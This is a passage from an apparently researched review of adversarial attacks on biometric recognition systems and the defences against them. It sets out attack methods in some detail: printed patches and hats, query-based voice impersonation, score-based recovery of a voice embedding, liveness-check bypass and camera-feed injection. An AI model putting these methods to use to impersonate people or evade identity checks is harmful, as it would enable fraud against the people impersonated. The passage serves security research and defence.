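| 143 people | B | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Impersonation with digitally added glasses had always worked on these two classifiers, but on camera, two of the six attempts mostly failed. The study showed that physical impersonation is possible, but three people and six targets are too few to estimate how often it works. A label attack on a small classifier is also weak evidence about systems that compare embeddings.

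### A sticker on a hat

*AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) attacked embeddings directly. Its printed sticker, worn on a hat, was meant to lower the similarity between the wearer and an ordinary photo of the same person. The researchers had full access to the target, a public ArcFace network, and tested only dodging.

Ten people aged 5 to 36 took part, facing the camera in even light. With the sticker, nine had a similarity below 0.2. Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because it would depend on the threshold. They cite ArcFace thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823, and those nine would not have matched at any of them. In most cases the similarity was more than 0.5 lower than with a plain hat. The study gives no results for an ordinary sticker, so some of the drop may come from adding a bright object near the face.

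Four of the ten also posed with their heads tilted or turned and in different lighting. The sticker still worked, but less well as the head tilted back and less of the sticker was visible. It also lowered similarity on other networks, but by less.

### How much the attacker needs to know

*FACESEC* covers more combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge than any of the physical trials, but the researchers added the objects digitally and never printed them. The table shows their results averaged over five classifiers, each trained to recognise 100 people. An attacker who knows only the training photos or only the network's design has to train a surrogate model.

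| Attack | Goal | Knows neither | Knows training photos | Knows network design | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change to whole image | Dodging | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Glasses | Dodging | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | Dodging | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | Dodging | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |
| Faint change to whole image | Impersonation | 16% | 22% | 58% | 97% |
| Glasses | Impersonation | 1% | 1% | 8% | 82% |
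| Stickers | Impersonation | 0% | 0% | 4% | 80% |
| Face mask | Impersonation | 1% | 1% | 7% | 82% |

Wearable objects worked nearly as well as whole-image changes when the attacker knew everything about the system, but they transferred badly to systems the attacker knew less about. Attackers with no knowledge of the system almost never managed to impersonate someone with a wearable object. Knowing the network's design helped them far more than knowing its training photos. Tong and colleagues suggest that a color grid suits a cloth mask because fabric can't reproduce fine detail. The mask with this coarse pattern also transferred best of the three objects.

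Systems that compare embeddings were easier to dodge. Glasses made with no knowledge of the target dodged one such system in 79% of cases and another in 54%, at a false accept rate of one in a thousand. Some of this success may come simply from the glasses covering the face. Impersonation with wearable objects still succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases.

Real printed objects would probably do worse than these simulated ones. But methods for making perturbations transfer have improved since 2021, so the near-zero figures may be out of date.

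### Recent trials with real people

In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) filmed ten people walking towards a camera with a printed patch on their foreheads. They had designed the patch using only similarity scores from ArcFace. ArcFace mistook the wearer for somebody else in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, did so in 92% to 99%.

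The study does not report the error rate for the same people without a patch. This omission matters most for FaceNet, because in digital tests a piece of another person's forehead was enough to defeat it in 68% of cases, compared with only 6% for ArcFace. The ArcFace result is therefore better evidence that the calculated pattern made the difference. The paper also contradicts itself by reporting results in outdoor daylight but describing the trial as indoor only in its limitations section.

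Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, ran a larger trial with a proper control. They painted patterns on 20 people's faces, took 1,120 photos and tested ten networks. Without paint, the networks correctly matched photos of the same person an average of 99.5% of the time. The average fell to 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the most effective calculated pattern. The three networks based on transformers, a newer design, stayed above 90%, while one FaceNet model fell to 48.7%.

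For the same best pattern, a simulation using an AI image generator had predicted an average accuracy of 26%. The simulation ranked the patterns correctly but greatly overestimated their effect, which is a good reason to distrust physical attacks tested only on a computer. Several participants said their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that phones use stricter thresholds, which would make dodging easier.

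*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on a commercial camera. Five volunteers held a phone near the mouth, its screen showing a pattern computed on three public networks. The camera failed to recognise them in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for patterns from earlier methods. Each method was tested in 125 trials, but on only five people. The researchers say that a blank screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, but they give no figures.

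All three trials used embedding similarity as the objective and tested only dodging. This limits what they imply for phones and banks, where the main worry is impersonation.

### Passing the liveness check

Developers call liveness testing presentation attack detection (PAD). An active check asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while a passive one examines an image or video without further instructions. An impersonator has to get past both the liveness check and the matcher:

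$$P(\text{accepted})=P(\text{passes as live})\times P(\text{matches}\mid\text{passes as live}).$$

If a pattern matches the victim half the time but passes as live only one time in ten, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time. Surveillance cameras often have no liveness check, so an attacker trying to dodge one often has to defeat only the matcher.

In principle, a liveness check that looks only for flat photos or a lack of movement should accept someone wearing patterned glasses, because the wearer is alive, has a three-dimensional face and can blink on request. The trials described above do not report how often the wearers would have passed such a check. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite an earlier attack, AT3D, which used 3D-printed adversarial textures worn on the face and could evade both recognition and anti-spoofing systems.

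Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, claim to have fooled matching and liveness checks together by reflecting a second face over the first. The evidence is weak on both counts:

- At a threshold that accepted one stranger in a hundred, the reflected person matched in between 0% and 7.3% of frames, depending on the network. The paper's headline figure of 32.75% comes from a more lenient threshold and consists mostly of matches with an uninvolved third person.
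- The liveness checks passed about 80% to 96% of the strongest attacks. But the "people" in the experiment were photos on a laptop screen, and the same checks passed 90% to 95% of these without any attack. A good check should have rejected them all.

Masks are a more proven threat. *UiAs* (2026) reports 30 attempts on each of 12 phone and tablet models, using realistic 3D masks of the enrolled users. Success rates ranged from 37% to 83% and averaged 64%, while flat images failed. These masks copy the user's appearance and do not use an adversarial perturbation.

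Liveness checks also reject genuine users, which limits how strict an operator can make them. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems with 634 volunteers. The vendors had aimed for a 1% rejection rate among genuine users. Only one system stayed below 3% on every phone and in every setting, and low light raised the odds of a wrong rejection about fourfold. The study did not measure how many attacks the systems caught.

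### Replacing the camera's picture

A presentation attack shows something to the camera. An injection attack replaces the camera's signal with the attacker's own image or video before it reaches the recognition software. Vakhshiteh and colleagues similarly distinguish physical attacks, which alter the face before capture, from digital ones, which alter the captured image.

Injecting a digital image in place of the camera feed avoids the printer, the lighting and the lens, so even a faint perturbation can reach the recognition system nearly intact. The digital success rates from earlier sections are relevant here, although compression, cropping and liveness software may still interfere. Remote identity checks are the obvious target because the camera belongs to the user, whereas a camera inside a border gate is much harder to tamper with.

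Presentation attacks and injection attacks need different tests. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks. It mainly measures the share of attacks that the liveness check accepts as genuine and the share of genuine users that it rejects. Testers report the first figure separately for each type of presentation attack. The standard does not cover injection attacks, for which the European standards body CEN published a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024.

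NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested how well passive software detects presentation attacks in ordinary two-dimensional images. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the test included 82 algorithms and that combining several improved detection. The test covered nine types of attack, according to ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program*. Good results on masks or printed photos would not show that an algorithm can spot patterned glasses on a live face. This kind of test also can't show whether a phone app would notice a replaced camera feed, because the testers supply the images.

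### Have criminals used these attacks?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using an adversarial perturbation against a biometric system. Researchers carried out the known successful attacks, including the dating-app test described earlier.

Criminals have defeated face recognition without calculating perturbations. In a case listed in ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, two people in China turned photos of other people into moving videos and injected them into a government tax system's face check. They collected about $77 million through false invoices. This was an injection attack, but the videos worked because they looked like the victims. Deepfakes, which are AI-generated videos of a person, and replayed recordings work for the same reason, so they don't require a perturbation either.

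The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful dodging attempt may appear in the logs only as a face that matched no one, and a successful impersonation looks like an ordinary login unless someone examines the image. Still, a criminal who can inject video has little need for a perturbation if a deepfake of the victim works.

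## Are voice, iris, fingerprint and other biometrics vulnerable in the same way?

Speaker recognition is vulnerable in much the same way as face recognition. Researchers have fooled commercial voice systems with altered audio, both supplied as files and played through loudspeakers. There is one detailed recent study of palmprints. The evidence on fingerprints, irises, veins and gait is much thinner, and some of it concerns matchers that do not use a learned embedding.

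### From recording to embedding

A speaker recognition system first measures how much energy a recording contains at different frequencies over time. A network turns these measurements into an embedding. As in face recognition, the system then compares embeddings using cosine similarity or a related statistical score, and checks the result against a threshold. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) lists x-vector, ECAPA-TDNN and ResNet-based networks as common choices. Older systems used i-vectors, which summarise a voice with a statistical model instead of a deep network.

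The attacker changes the speech waveform, which software stores as a list of numbers between -1 and 1, often 16,000 per second. At that rate, three seconds of speech contain 48,000 numbers. Under the assumptions used earlier for a face image, an aligned perturbation would move a linear output about 175 times as far as random noise, compared with 155 times for the image.

A perturbation budget usually limits the change to each number. Studies also report the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the speech divided by the power of the perturbation. At 30 decibels the speech is 1,000 times as powerful as the perturbation, and at 10 decibels it is 10 times as powerful.

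### FakeBob

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, introduced an attack called FakeBob. It starts from one person's recording and alters it until the system accepts it as another person's, using only the system's scores. For one-to-one verification, it minimises

$$f(x)=\max\{\theta-S(x),\,-\kappa\},$$

where $S(x)$ is the similarity score, $\theta$ is the score needed for a match, and $\kappa$ works as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. With $\kappa=0$ and a system that compares embeddings, this is a feature-space attack that stops at the threshold. When the system has to pick one of several enrolled speakers, the loss also compares the target's score with the highest score among the others.

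An outsider does not know $\theta$, so FakeBob estimates it by gradually raising a rejected recording's score until the system accepts it. The outsider cannot calculate a gradient either. FakeBob therefore adds 50 different random noises $u_j$ to the recording, submits all 50 versions and estimates

$$\nabla f(x)\approx\frac{1}{50\,\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{50} f(x+\sigma u_j)\,u_j,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The noises come in opposite pairs, and each pair shows which of two directions lowers the loss. The attack then takes a gradient sign step, so every step costs 50 queries.

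FakeBob succeeded in 99% of attempts on two open-source systems, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 decibels. Getting the i-vector system to identify one speaker as a chosen member of an enrolled group took about 4,300 queries on average, with an average of 1,600 when the two speakers had the same gender and 7,000 when they did not. However, both systems accepted roughly one stranger in ten even without an attack.

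The test on Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service, is more convincing because the service accepted only 0.15% of strangers. The researchers enrolled five people and attacked each with recordings of 20 others. All the attacks succeeded, taking about 2,500 queries on average.

Microsoft's Azure service did not return numerical scores, so Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on an open-source system and hoped they would transfer to Azure. In the speaker identification task, Azure identified 26% of the altered recordings as the target. The perturbation had about a fifth of the speech's power. Azure's verification service was harder to fool. It returned a "too noisy" error for 190 of 200 recordings and accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports this as a 10% success rate, but it is 0.5% of all the recordings.

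Chen and colleagues also played altered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on a phone a metre away. Azure identified 70% of these as the target, but the researchers had played only recordings that already worked as files. If the recordings that failed as files are included, the rate would be about 18%. On the i-vector system, the success rate fell from 100% at one metre to 40% at four metres and 10% at eight.

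People could usually hear the stronger perturbations. In a listening test, 85% of answers reported noise in altered recordings that still worked as attacks after playback, compared with 11% for ordinary recordings.

### Voice assistants and commercial services

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *QFA2SR*, attacked commercial speaker recognition systems without querying them to design the perturbation. They computed it using several surrogate networks together, while simulating echoes, background noise and changes in speed. The attacker needs recordings of the victim, but not the ones used for enrollment.

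When the researchers submitted audio files, 89.6% passed as the chosen speaker on Azure, and 96% did so on a service from Jingdong within four attempts. When played through a loudspeaker to real devices, the recordings passed as the chosen speaker in 60% of cases on Google Assistant, 46% on Apple's Siri and 70% on Alibaba's TMall Genie. The evidence from physical tests of impersonation is therefore stronger for voices than for faces, where recent trials with real people have mostly tested dodging. However, a voice assistant may use a more lenient threshold than a bank, and companies may have changed these systems since 2023.

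In the same study, cross-entropy and the margin loss, the usual losses for attacks on image labels, transferred less well than losses that the researchers had tailored to speaker recognition. The tailored losses also use the system's scores for enrolled speakers, so this result does not show whether attacking embeddings works better than attacking labels.

An attack on voice recognition is still harder when the audio has to be played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, attacked eight speaker recognition models using three playback and three recording devices. Their basic attack stops changing the file as soon as it passes the threshold, which leaves no margin for the effects of the loudspeaker, room and microphone. They then trained a network to simulate playback and computed the perturbation through it.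 This raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points, to at least 33.5%.

### Impersonating a voice the attacker has never heard

FakeBob needs thousands of queries partly because a waveform has so many values. Its 50 noises form 25 opposite pairs, so each gradient estimate covers only 25 directions in a 48,000-dimensional space. The cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is then about $\sqrt{25/48{,}000}$, or 0.02. In a space of 512 dimensions, the same 50 queries would give about 0.22.

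Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, searched among embeddings and turned them into speech. Their attacker has no recording of the victim and does not know the target network, but can claim the victim's identity, submit any speech and see the similarity score. Hwang and colleagues point out that an app may receive this score from the company's server even if the screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected". The attack produces synthetic speech, so there is no original recording to stay close to and therefore no perturbation budget.

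The 100-score attack on faces ends by turning an estimated embedding into a picture. There was no good way to do the same for voices, because text-to-speech programs that accept a speaker embedding did not preserve identity well enough. To test one of them, YourTTS, the researchers computed a recording's embedding, generated speech from it and computed the embedding of that speech. The two embeddings had an average similarity of 0.40, compared with 0.65 for two real recordings of the same person and 0.14 for recordings of different people.

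The researchers retrained YourTTS with a fixed text, which let them use recordings without transcripts. One part of the new loss rewards speech whose embedding matches the input embedding. This alone raised the similarity to 0.90. Adding a second part, which preserves the similarities between different speakers, lowered the figure to 0.84 on their own network but made attacks on other networks more successful.

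Hwang and colleagues used the retrained generator in two attacks. One repeats FakeBob's gradient estimation, but adjusts the numbers that go into the generator instead of the waveform. The other submits 50 ordinary recordings chosen in advance. If the rows of a matrix $A$ hold these recordings' embeddings on the attacker's own network, and $s$ is the list of 50 scores, the attacker estimates the victim's embedding as

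$$\hat{x}=\frac{A^{+}s}{\|A^{+}s\|}.$$

Here $A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$, which gives the shortest vector that fits the scores as closely as possible. The generator then turns $\hat{x}$ into speech.

The table gives results on five open networks. The stricter threshold comes from a standard cost formula that penalises false accepts more heavily than the equal error rate does. Query counts for the three searches are averages over successful attacks.

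| Attack | Queries, EER threshold | Success | Queries, stricter threshold | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on the waveform | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 | 100% |
| Search with the original YourTTS | 4,400 | 97% | 11,000 | 73% |
| Search with the retrained generator | 300 | 100% | 800 | 100% |
| 50 fixed recordings | 50 | 62–92% | 50 | 17–60% |

The original YourTTS also takes an embedding as input, so a smaller search space is not enough. Small changes to that embedding must also change the speaker's identity predictably.

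The fixed attack has the same geometry as the one on faces. With 50 probes in 512 dimensions, the formula for randomly placed templates predicts a similarity of about $\sqrt{50/512}=0.31$ between the estimated and true embeddings. The measured averages were 0.30 to 0.32. One target network had an EER threshold of 0.34, so the estimate alone would often have fallen short, yet 92% of the attacks on that network succeeded. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the generator makes the estimate less noisy. It was trained on embeddings of real speech, so it tends to turn a noisy embedding into something closer to a real voice.

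The researchers did not test any commercial system. Large providers had restricted such research by early 2025, and two smaller companies did not give permission. The researchers expect the attack to work on commercial services because these use similar networks, but this is conjecture. They also did not try to defeat a liveness check. One deepfake detector flagged only 12.6% of their synthetic recordings, against 8.1% of genuine recordings and 55.9% of those from the original YourTTS. A detector trained on this kind of synthetic speech might do better.

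### Palmprints

Some payment and access systems recognise people from a contactless picture of the palm. In *CAAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a cross-shaped patch that an attacker could wear on the palm, and tested it on seven networks. The patch covers about 4% of the aligned picture and interrupts the long lines that palmprint networks rely on. The same patch works on many palms.

The attack's loss includes both a label-space term, the margin between the target network's class scores, and a feature-space term, the distance between embeddings on a separate network. In tests where any wrong identity counted as success, the embedding distance helped the label attack only in combination with the other components. Adding it to a basic version of the attack made almost no difference, but adding it to the otherwise complete attack raised success on a palmprint network called CompNet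 from 84.5% to 99.8%.

Averaged across the seven networks, the patch caused a wrong identification in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable. On the two harder datasets, it succeeded in 84% to 100% of cases on three networks designed for palmprints, but in only 0% to 25% on four general-purpose image networks. Every impersonation test used the same target person, so the results do not show how much success varies between targets. The tests also used the networks as classifiers and did not compare an embedding with a stored template using a threshold.

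Liu and colleagues then printed the patch and photographed it on ten people's palms with a smartphone. They report high success at causing errors and lower success at impersonation, but they took 20 pictures per person and counted the attack as successful if any one picture worked. If each picture had an independent 10% chance of success, the attack would still count as successful for about 88% of people. In the digital tests, most of the improvement over the basic attack came from adjusting the patch's position, size and brightness to each picture, which a printed patch can't do by itself.

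Research on palmprints has focused mainly on other threats. *Deep Learning in Palmprint Recognition* (2025) describes attacks that rebuild a palmprint from a stored template and attacks that show the sensor a photo or screen.

### Matchers that use hand-designed features

Many fingerprint matchers compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. Software records each point's position and angle, aligns the two prints and counts the points that correspond. Faint changes to many pixels can add up in a neural network, but unless they break, join or move a ridge, the list of points and the score stay the same.

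Suppose two prints of one finger share 30 ridge points and the matcher requires 12 for a match. To avoid recognition, an attacker has to spoil at least 19 of the shared points. To impersonate somebody else, the attacker has to create at least 12 points in the right places and at the right angles, which means redrawing ridges. Faint noise does neither, but if the software uses a neural network to find the ridge points, an attacker may be able to fool that network.

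*AdvBiom* (2023) shifts a fingerprint's ridge points and then distorts the whole print, in a way meant to keep it looking natural. The altered images evaded two commercial matchers and one based on a deep network. This was a dodging attack, so it does not show that a similar change could impersonate a chosen person.

*Fingerprint Template Invertibility* (2022) rebuilt fingerprint images from stored templates, which is a different attack from perturbing an image, and tested them on deep-network and minutiae matchers. Images rebuilt from a deep network's embeddings reliably matched on the same network but not on minutiae matchers. Images rebuilt from minutiae matched on several minutiae matchers but did much worse on the deep network. An attack that relies on one type of feature may therefore fail against a matcher that uses the other.

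Hand-designed features do not always give this protection. A conventional iris matcher applies fixed filters to the texture of the iris and records whether each response is positive or negative. It stores these results as a string of bits, called an iris code, and compares two codes by counting the bits that differ. Each filter sums over many pixels, so faint changes to those pixels can add up and flip bits whose responses were close to zero. The attacker's main difficulty is that each bit jumps between two values, so it has no useful gradient.

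Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples to Fool Iris Recognition Systems*, got around this by training a neural network to imitate how iris codes are produced, then running the iterated gradient sign method on that network. Their study covers targeted and untargeted attacks in white-box and black-box settings. The attack alters the iris image itself, so the study does not show that a perturbation would survive capture by an iris camera.

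Some cash machines recognise customers by the veins in a finger. *Analysis of Master Vein Attacks on Finger Vein Recognition Systems* (2022) generated images designed to match as many people as possible on Miura's well-known hand-designed matcher. The best vein-like images had a false accept rate of 88.8%, and images that did not look like veins reached 94.2%. These results show that a hand-designed matcher can be extremely easy to fool, but the study did not test small perturbations of existing images.

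Attacks also exist for neural networks that recognise palm veins. *MsMemoryGAN* (2024) describes a defence against them, tested on two public vein datasets.

### Gait

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk, usually from a sequence of black-and-white silhouettes. Slightly changing a pixel's brightness is of little use here, because rounding the pixel back to black or white removes the change. *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (2020) instead deformed the silhouette in a few frames. *Deep Gait Recognition* (2021), a survey, reports that GaitSet, a leading network at the time, had low robustness to this attack.

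Faint noise can still affect some gait systems. *GaitProtector* (2026) found that about 2.8% of the pixels in two datasets had intermediate grey values, and most gait networks do not force these values to black or white. It argues that effective protection from recognition must change the silhouette's shape and motion. Editing a silhouette file is much easier than walking differently past a camera. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) describes attacks that present something to the sensor as relatively unexplored.

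### How strong is the evidence for each biometric?

The table ranks biometrics by the evidence that adversarial attacks work against them, not by how secure they are. A biometric with little such evidence may have been tested less.

| Biometric | Systems attacked | Best evidence | Tested through a sensor | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Learned embeddings, including commercial services | Impersonation and dodging | Yes, but recent trials mostly tested dodging | Strong |
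| Voice | Learned embeddings and older statistical models, including commercial services | Impersonation of chosen speakers | Yes, including three voice assistants | Strong |
| Palmprint | Neural networks used as classifiers | Wrong identification in 92–98% of digital tests | Yes, with ten people and a lenient measure of success | Moderate |
| Finger vein | One hand-designed matcher | Generated images with false accept rates up to 94% | No, image files | Moderate for that matcher |
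| Fingerprint | Two commercial matchers and one deep network | Dodging by moving ridge points | No, image files | Limited |
| Iris | Iris codes | Gradient attack through an imitation network | No, image files | Limited |
| Gait | Neural networks that use silhouettes | Low robustness of GaitSet to changes in a few frames | No, silhouette files | Limited |

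## Can recognition systems be made to resist these attacks?

Recognition systems can be made only partly resistant to these attacks. Special training makes face recognition much harder to fool and only slightly lowers its accuracy on ordinary photos, but attackers who can compute gradients on the defended network still often succeed. Detectors catch some kinds of attack almost every time and miss others. Mathematical guarantees exist, but only for changes below a certain size.

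The results also depend on what the attacker knew. A defence can look strong only because the attacker designed the attack for an undefended network. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test, and published evaluations often leave it out.

### Training on adversarial faces

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training set and teaches the network to treat them like the originals. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, the goal is

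$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner step attacks the network by searching for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The network only learns to resist the changes that the attack finds, so training with a weak attack can make the network seem more robust than it is.

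Training a network on adversarial examples can leave it vulnerable to a stronger version of the same attack. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Zhong and Deng trained a network on digits altered by the fast gradient sign method. It then classified 99.9% of such digits correctly, but only 3.1% of digits altered by the iterated version of the attack. The network seems to have learned to infer the correct label from the single-step changes instead of learning to resist them.

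For face recognition, the inner attack can target either the label or the embedding. Training on label attacks may leave the embeddings vulnerable, because a network can keep every label correct while its embeddings move a long way. In the earlier example with embeddings on a circle, a face at 31 degrees was still labelled A but no longer matched A's template.

Label training also protects only the boundaries between people in the training set, but the system has to recognise people outside it. This argument is mostly theoretical, because Zhong and Deng did not test label training on faces. In both of their papers, they trained their defended face networks on embedding attacks.

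### Triplet regularisation

Zhong and Deng's 2019 defence, margin-based triplet embedding regularisation (MTER), adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For a source photo $x_s$ and a photo $x_t$ of somebody else, it first runs the iterated feature attack to find a perturbation $\Delta$ that moves the source's embedding towards the other person's. It then applies the penalty

$$\max\Big(0,\ m+\|E(x_s+\Delta)-E(x_s)\|_2^2-\|E(x_s+\Delta)-E(x_t)\|_2^2\Big),$$

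where $E$ is the unit-length embedding. The penalty disappears only when the altered photo is closer to its original than to the other person by at least the margin $m$, measured in squared distance. Training repeats the attack on the updated network, so the network keeps facing new perturbations.

The margin sets how far an attack can move the embedding before the network is penalised. If the two people's embeddings are at right angles and the attack moves one straight towards the other, a margin of 0.2 allows a movement of about 41 degrees, while a margin of 1.4 allows only about 15. Zhong and Deng used 0.2 for the network trained on WebFace, 1.2 for VGGFace2 and 1.4 for MS1M, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

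They compared MTER with plain adversarial training, which only adds faces altered by the feature attack to the training data. They used the test described earlier, in which the attacker alters every LFW photo to match each of five people. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and the accuracy on ordinary clips from YouTube Faces, a video test set.

| Training photos | Defence | Feature attack, 5 levels | Feature attack, 10 levels | Label attack, 10 levels | Accuracy on YouTube Faces |
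|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | None | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| WebFace | Adversarial training | 5.7% | 49.5% | 0.8% | 94.7% |
| WebFace | MTER | 3.5% | 27.4% | 0.1% | 94.8% |
| VGGFace2 | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |
| VGGFace2 | Adversarial training | 5.5% | 63.8% | 0.1% | 97.2% |
| VGGFace2 | MTER | 6.1% | 35.6% | 0.1% | 97.5% |
| MS1M | None | 100% | 100% | 69.2% | 97.0% |
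| MS1M | Adversarial training | 20.1% | 62.6% | 0.1% | 96.2% |
| MS1M | MTER | 7.9% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| MS1M, then VGGFace2 | MTER | 6.2% | 19.5% | 0.1% | 96.8% |

The label attack never succeeded against the MS1M network, but the feature attack with the same budget succeeded 61.4% of the time. A researcher who tried only the label attack would therefore have wrongly thought the network immune. As in the earlier comparison, the label attack had a harder task because it had to hit one exact identity. The feature attack is the relevant test because a real system uses the threshold.

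The defence works much better against the smaller budget. Doubling the budget from 5 levels to 10 at least tripled the attack success rate on every defended network. MTER clearly beat plain adversarial training at 10 levels on WebFace and VGGFace2, but made almost no difference on MS1M until Zhong and Deng fine-tuned the network on VGGFace2, which has far fewer identities.

These tests are more convincing than most because the attacker could compute gradients on the defended network itself. However, the attack took only about a dozen steps from a single starting point. A longer attack with several random starts might be more effective.

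Accuracy on ordinary photos fell by at most 0.2 percentage points on LFW and 0.9 on YouTube Faces. The loss could be larger in a bank's system, because both tests are fairly easy and neither measures errors at a false accept rate of one in a million.

### An information bottleneck

Xie and colleagues tried to remove the details that an attacker could exploit. They wanted features $Z$ that reveal a lot about the person's identity $Y$ but little else about the image $X$, which they express as

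$$\max\ I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(Z;X).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises extra detail. A faint noise pattern unrelated to identity should then have less influence on the features.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a deep network, so Xie and colleagues started from an existing approximation, the deep variational information bottleneck. In that method, the network turns each image into a cloud of possible features, described by a centre and a spread. Training rewards the network when random points from the cloud produce the right identity, and penalises clouds that differ from a standard bell curve around the origin.

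That penalty is a problem for recognition because it pulls everyone's features towards the same place. Xie and colleagues therefore project the features onto a sphere of radius $R$:

$$z'=R\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}.$$

After projection, only a feature's direction matters, so different people's features can be far apart in angle even if the original features were all near the origin. The network is trained to correctly classify random points from a small sphere around each projected feature, which pushes different people's spheres apart.

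Finally, training adds an adversarial copy of each image, made with one gradient step of length 0.1. These copies shift the small spheres, and the network can keep them from colliding only by reducing the movement or leaving more space between them. At test time, the system drops the randomness and compares the projected centres by cosine distance.

The robustness index is the average size of the smallest change found that produces a match. On LFW, it was 4.602 for the complete method, 1.393 for the original information bottleneck and 0.572 for SphereFace. The complete method was also more accurate than SphereFace, with an equal error rate of 1.59% against 1.93%. Xie and colleagues did not test the projection and the adversarial samples separately, so it is unclear which helped more.

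The main objection is that they tried no adaptive attack. Their modified Carlini-Wagner attack used the defended network's gradients, but they did not adjust it to the defence or try any alternative. If the bottleneck made the gradients hard to follow, a high index may only mean that the attack missed a smaller change. A useful check would be to make adversarial faces on SphereFace and try them on the defended network. If those faces matched with smaller changes than the direct attack needed, the index would be too high.

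Even if the index is right, the protection is limited. Under the earlier assumption about pixel scale, the index corresponds to a typical change of about 6 brightness levels per value, compared with three quarters of a level for SphereFace. The changes left visible stripes on the faces, which might alert a border officer but not an unattended system.

### Defended networks on a fixed set of altered photos

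Zhong and Deng tested four simple defences on TALFW, their public set of altered LFW photos. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on MS-Celeb-1M with the ArcFace loss.

| Defence | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.78% | 54.15% |
| Selective dropout | 99.52% | 72.77% |
| JPEG compression | 99.55% | 73.93% |
| Gaussian blur | 99.57% | 77.95% |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 99.62% | 82.17% |

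Selective dropout switches off the filters that perturbations disturb most, here 5% of the filters in four layers. The JPEG compression was heavy, at quality 20 out of 100. The undefended network did little better than guessing on the attacked photos, and adversarial training recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell only slightly, but the number of errors among LFW's 6,000 pairs roughly doubled, from about 13 to between 23 and 29.

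Zhong and Deng made the TALFW photos before choosing these four defences and did not tune the photos to any of them. An attacker who expected blurring could attack $f(\text{blur}(x))$ instead of $f(x)$. Computing the gradient through the blur is easy because blurring only averages neighbouring pixels. The 77.95% for blur therefore probably overstates its protection against an attacker who knows about it. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which removes the gradient, but an attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation. Adversarial training has no separate processing step to work around, though an attacker with the trained network could still search for its remaining weak points.

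### StyleAT and attacks that change the face

Defences against faint noise do not necessarily help against natural-looking changes to age, pose or lighting. Shapira and colleagues designed StyleAT to resist these semantic attacks. They also built a new attack, BoundStyle, because existing ones were too slow to run repeatedly during training.

BoundStyle uses the image generator StyleGAN3. It finds a code $l$ from which the generator $G$ reproduces the original photo, then changes the code by $\delta$ to lower the similarity to an enrolled photo $x_e$ of the same person:

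$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\ \text{sim}\big(F(C(G(l+\delta))),\ F(C(x_e))\big).$$

Here $F$ is the recognition network, $C$ crops and aligns the face, and $\beta$ limits the change to the code. This is a feature-space dodging attack, but its budget applies to the generator's code instead of the pixels. The directions it used most changed the person's apparent age, the lighting and the angle of the head. The attack takes about 8 seconds per photo, compared with 79 seconds for DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that uses a diffusion model.

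StyleAT fine-tunes an existing recognition network on three versions of each photo: the original, one edited by BoundStyle, and one with faint pixel noise added to the edited face. Each version contributes a triplet loss

$$\max\big(0,\ \text{sim}(a,n)-\text{sim}(a,p)+\mu\big),$$

where $a$ is the embedding of the photo, $p$ belongs to another photo of the same person and $n$ to the most similar photo of anyone else in the batch. To save time, the BoundStyle attack used in training takes only 3 steps, while the tests use 30. Fine-tuning one network took about four days on eight graphics cards, after another nine card-days of preparation.

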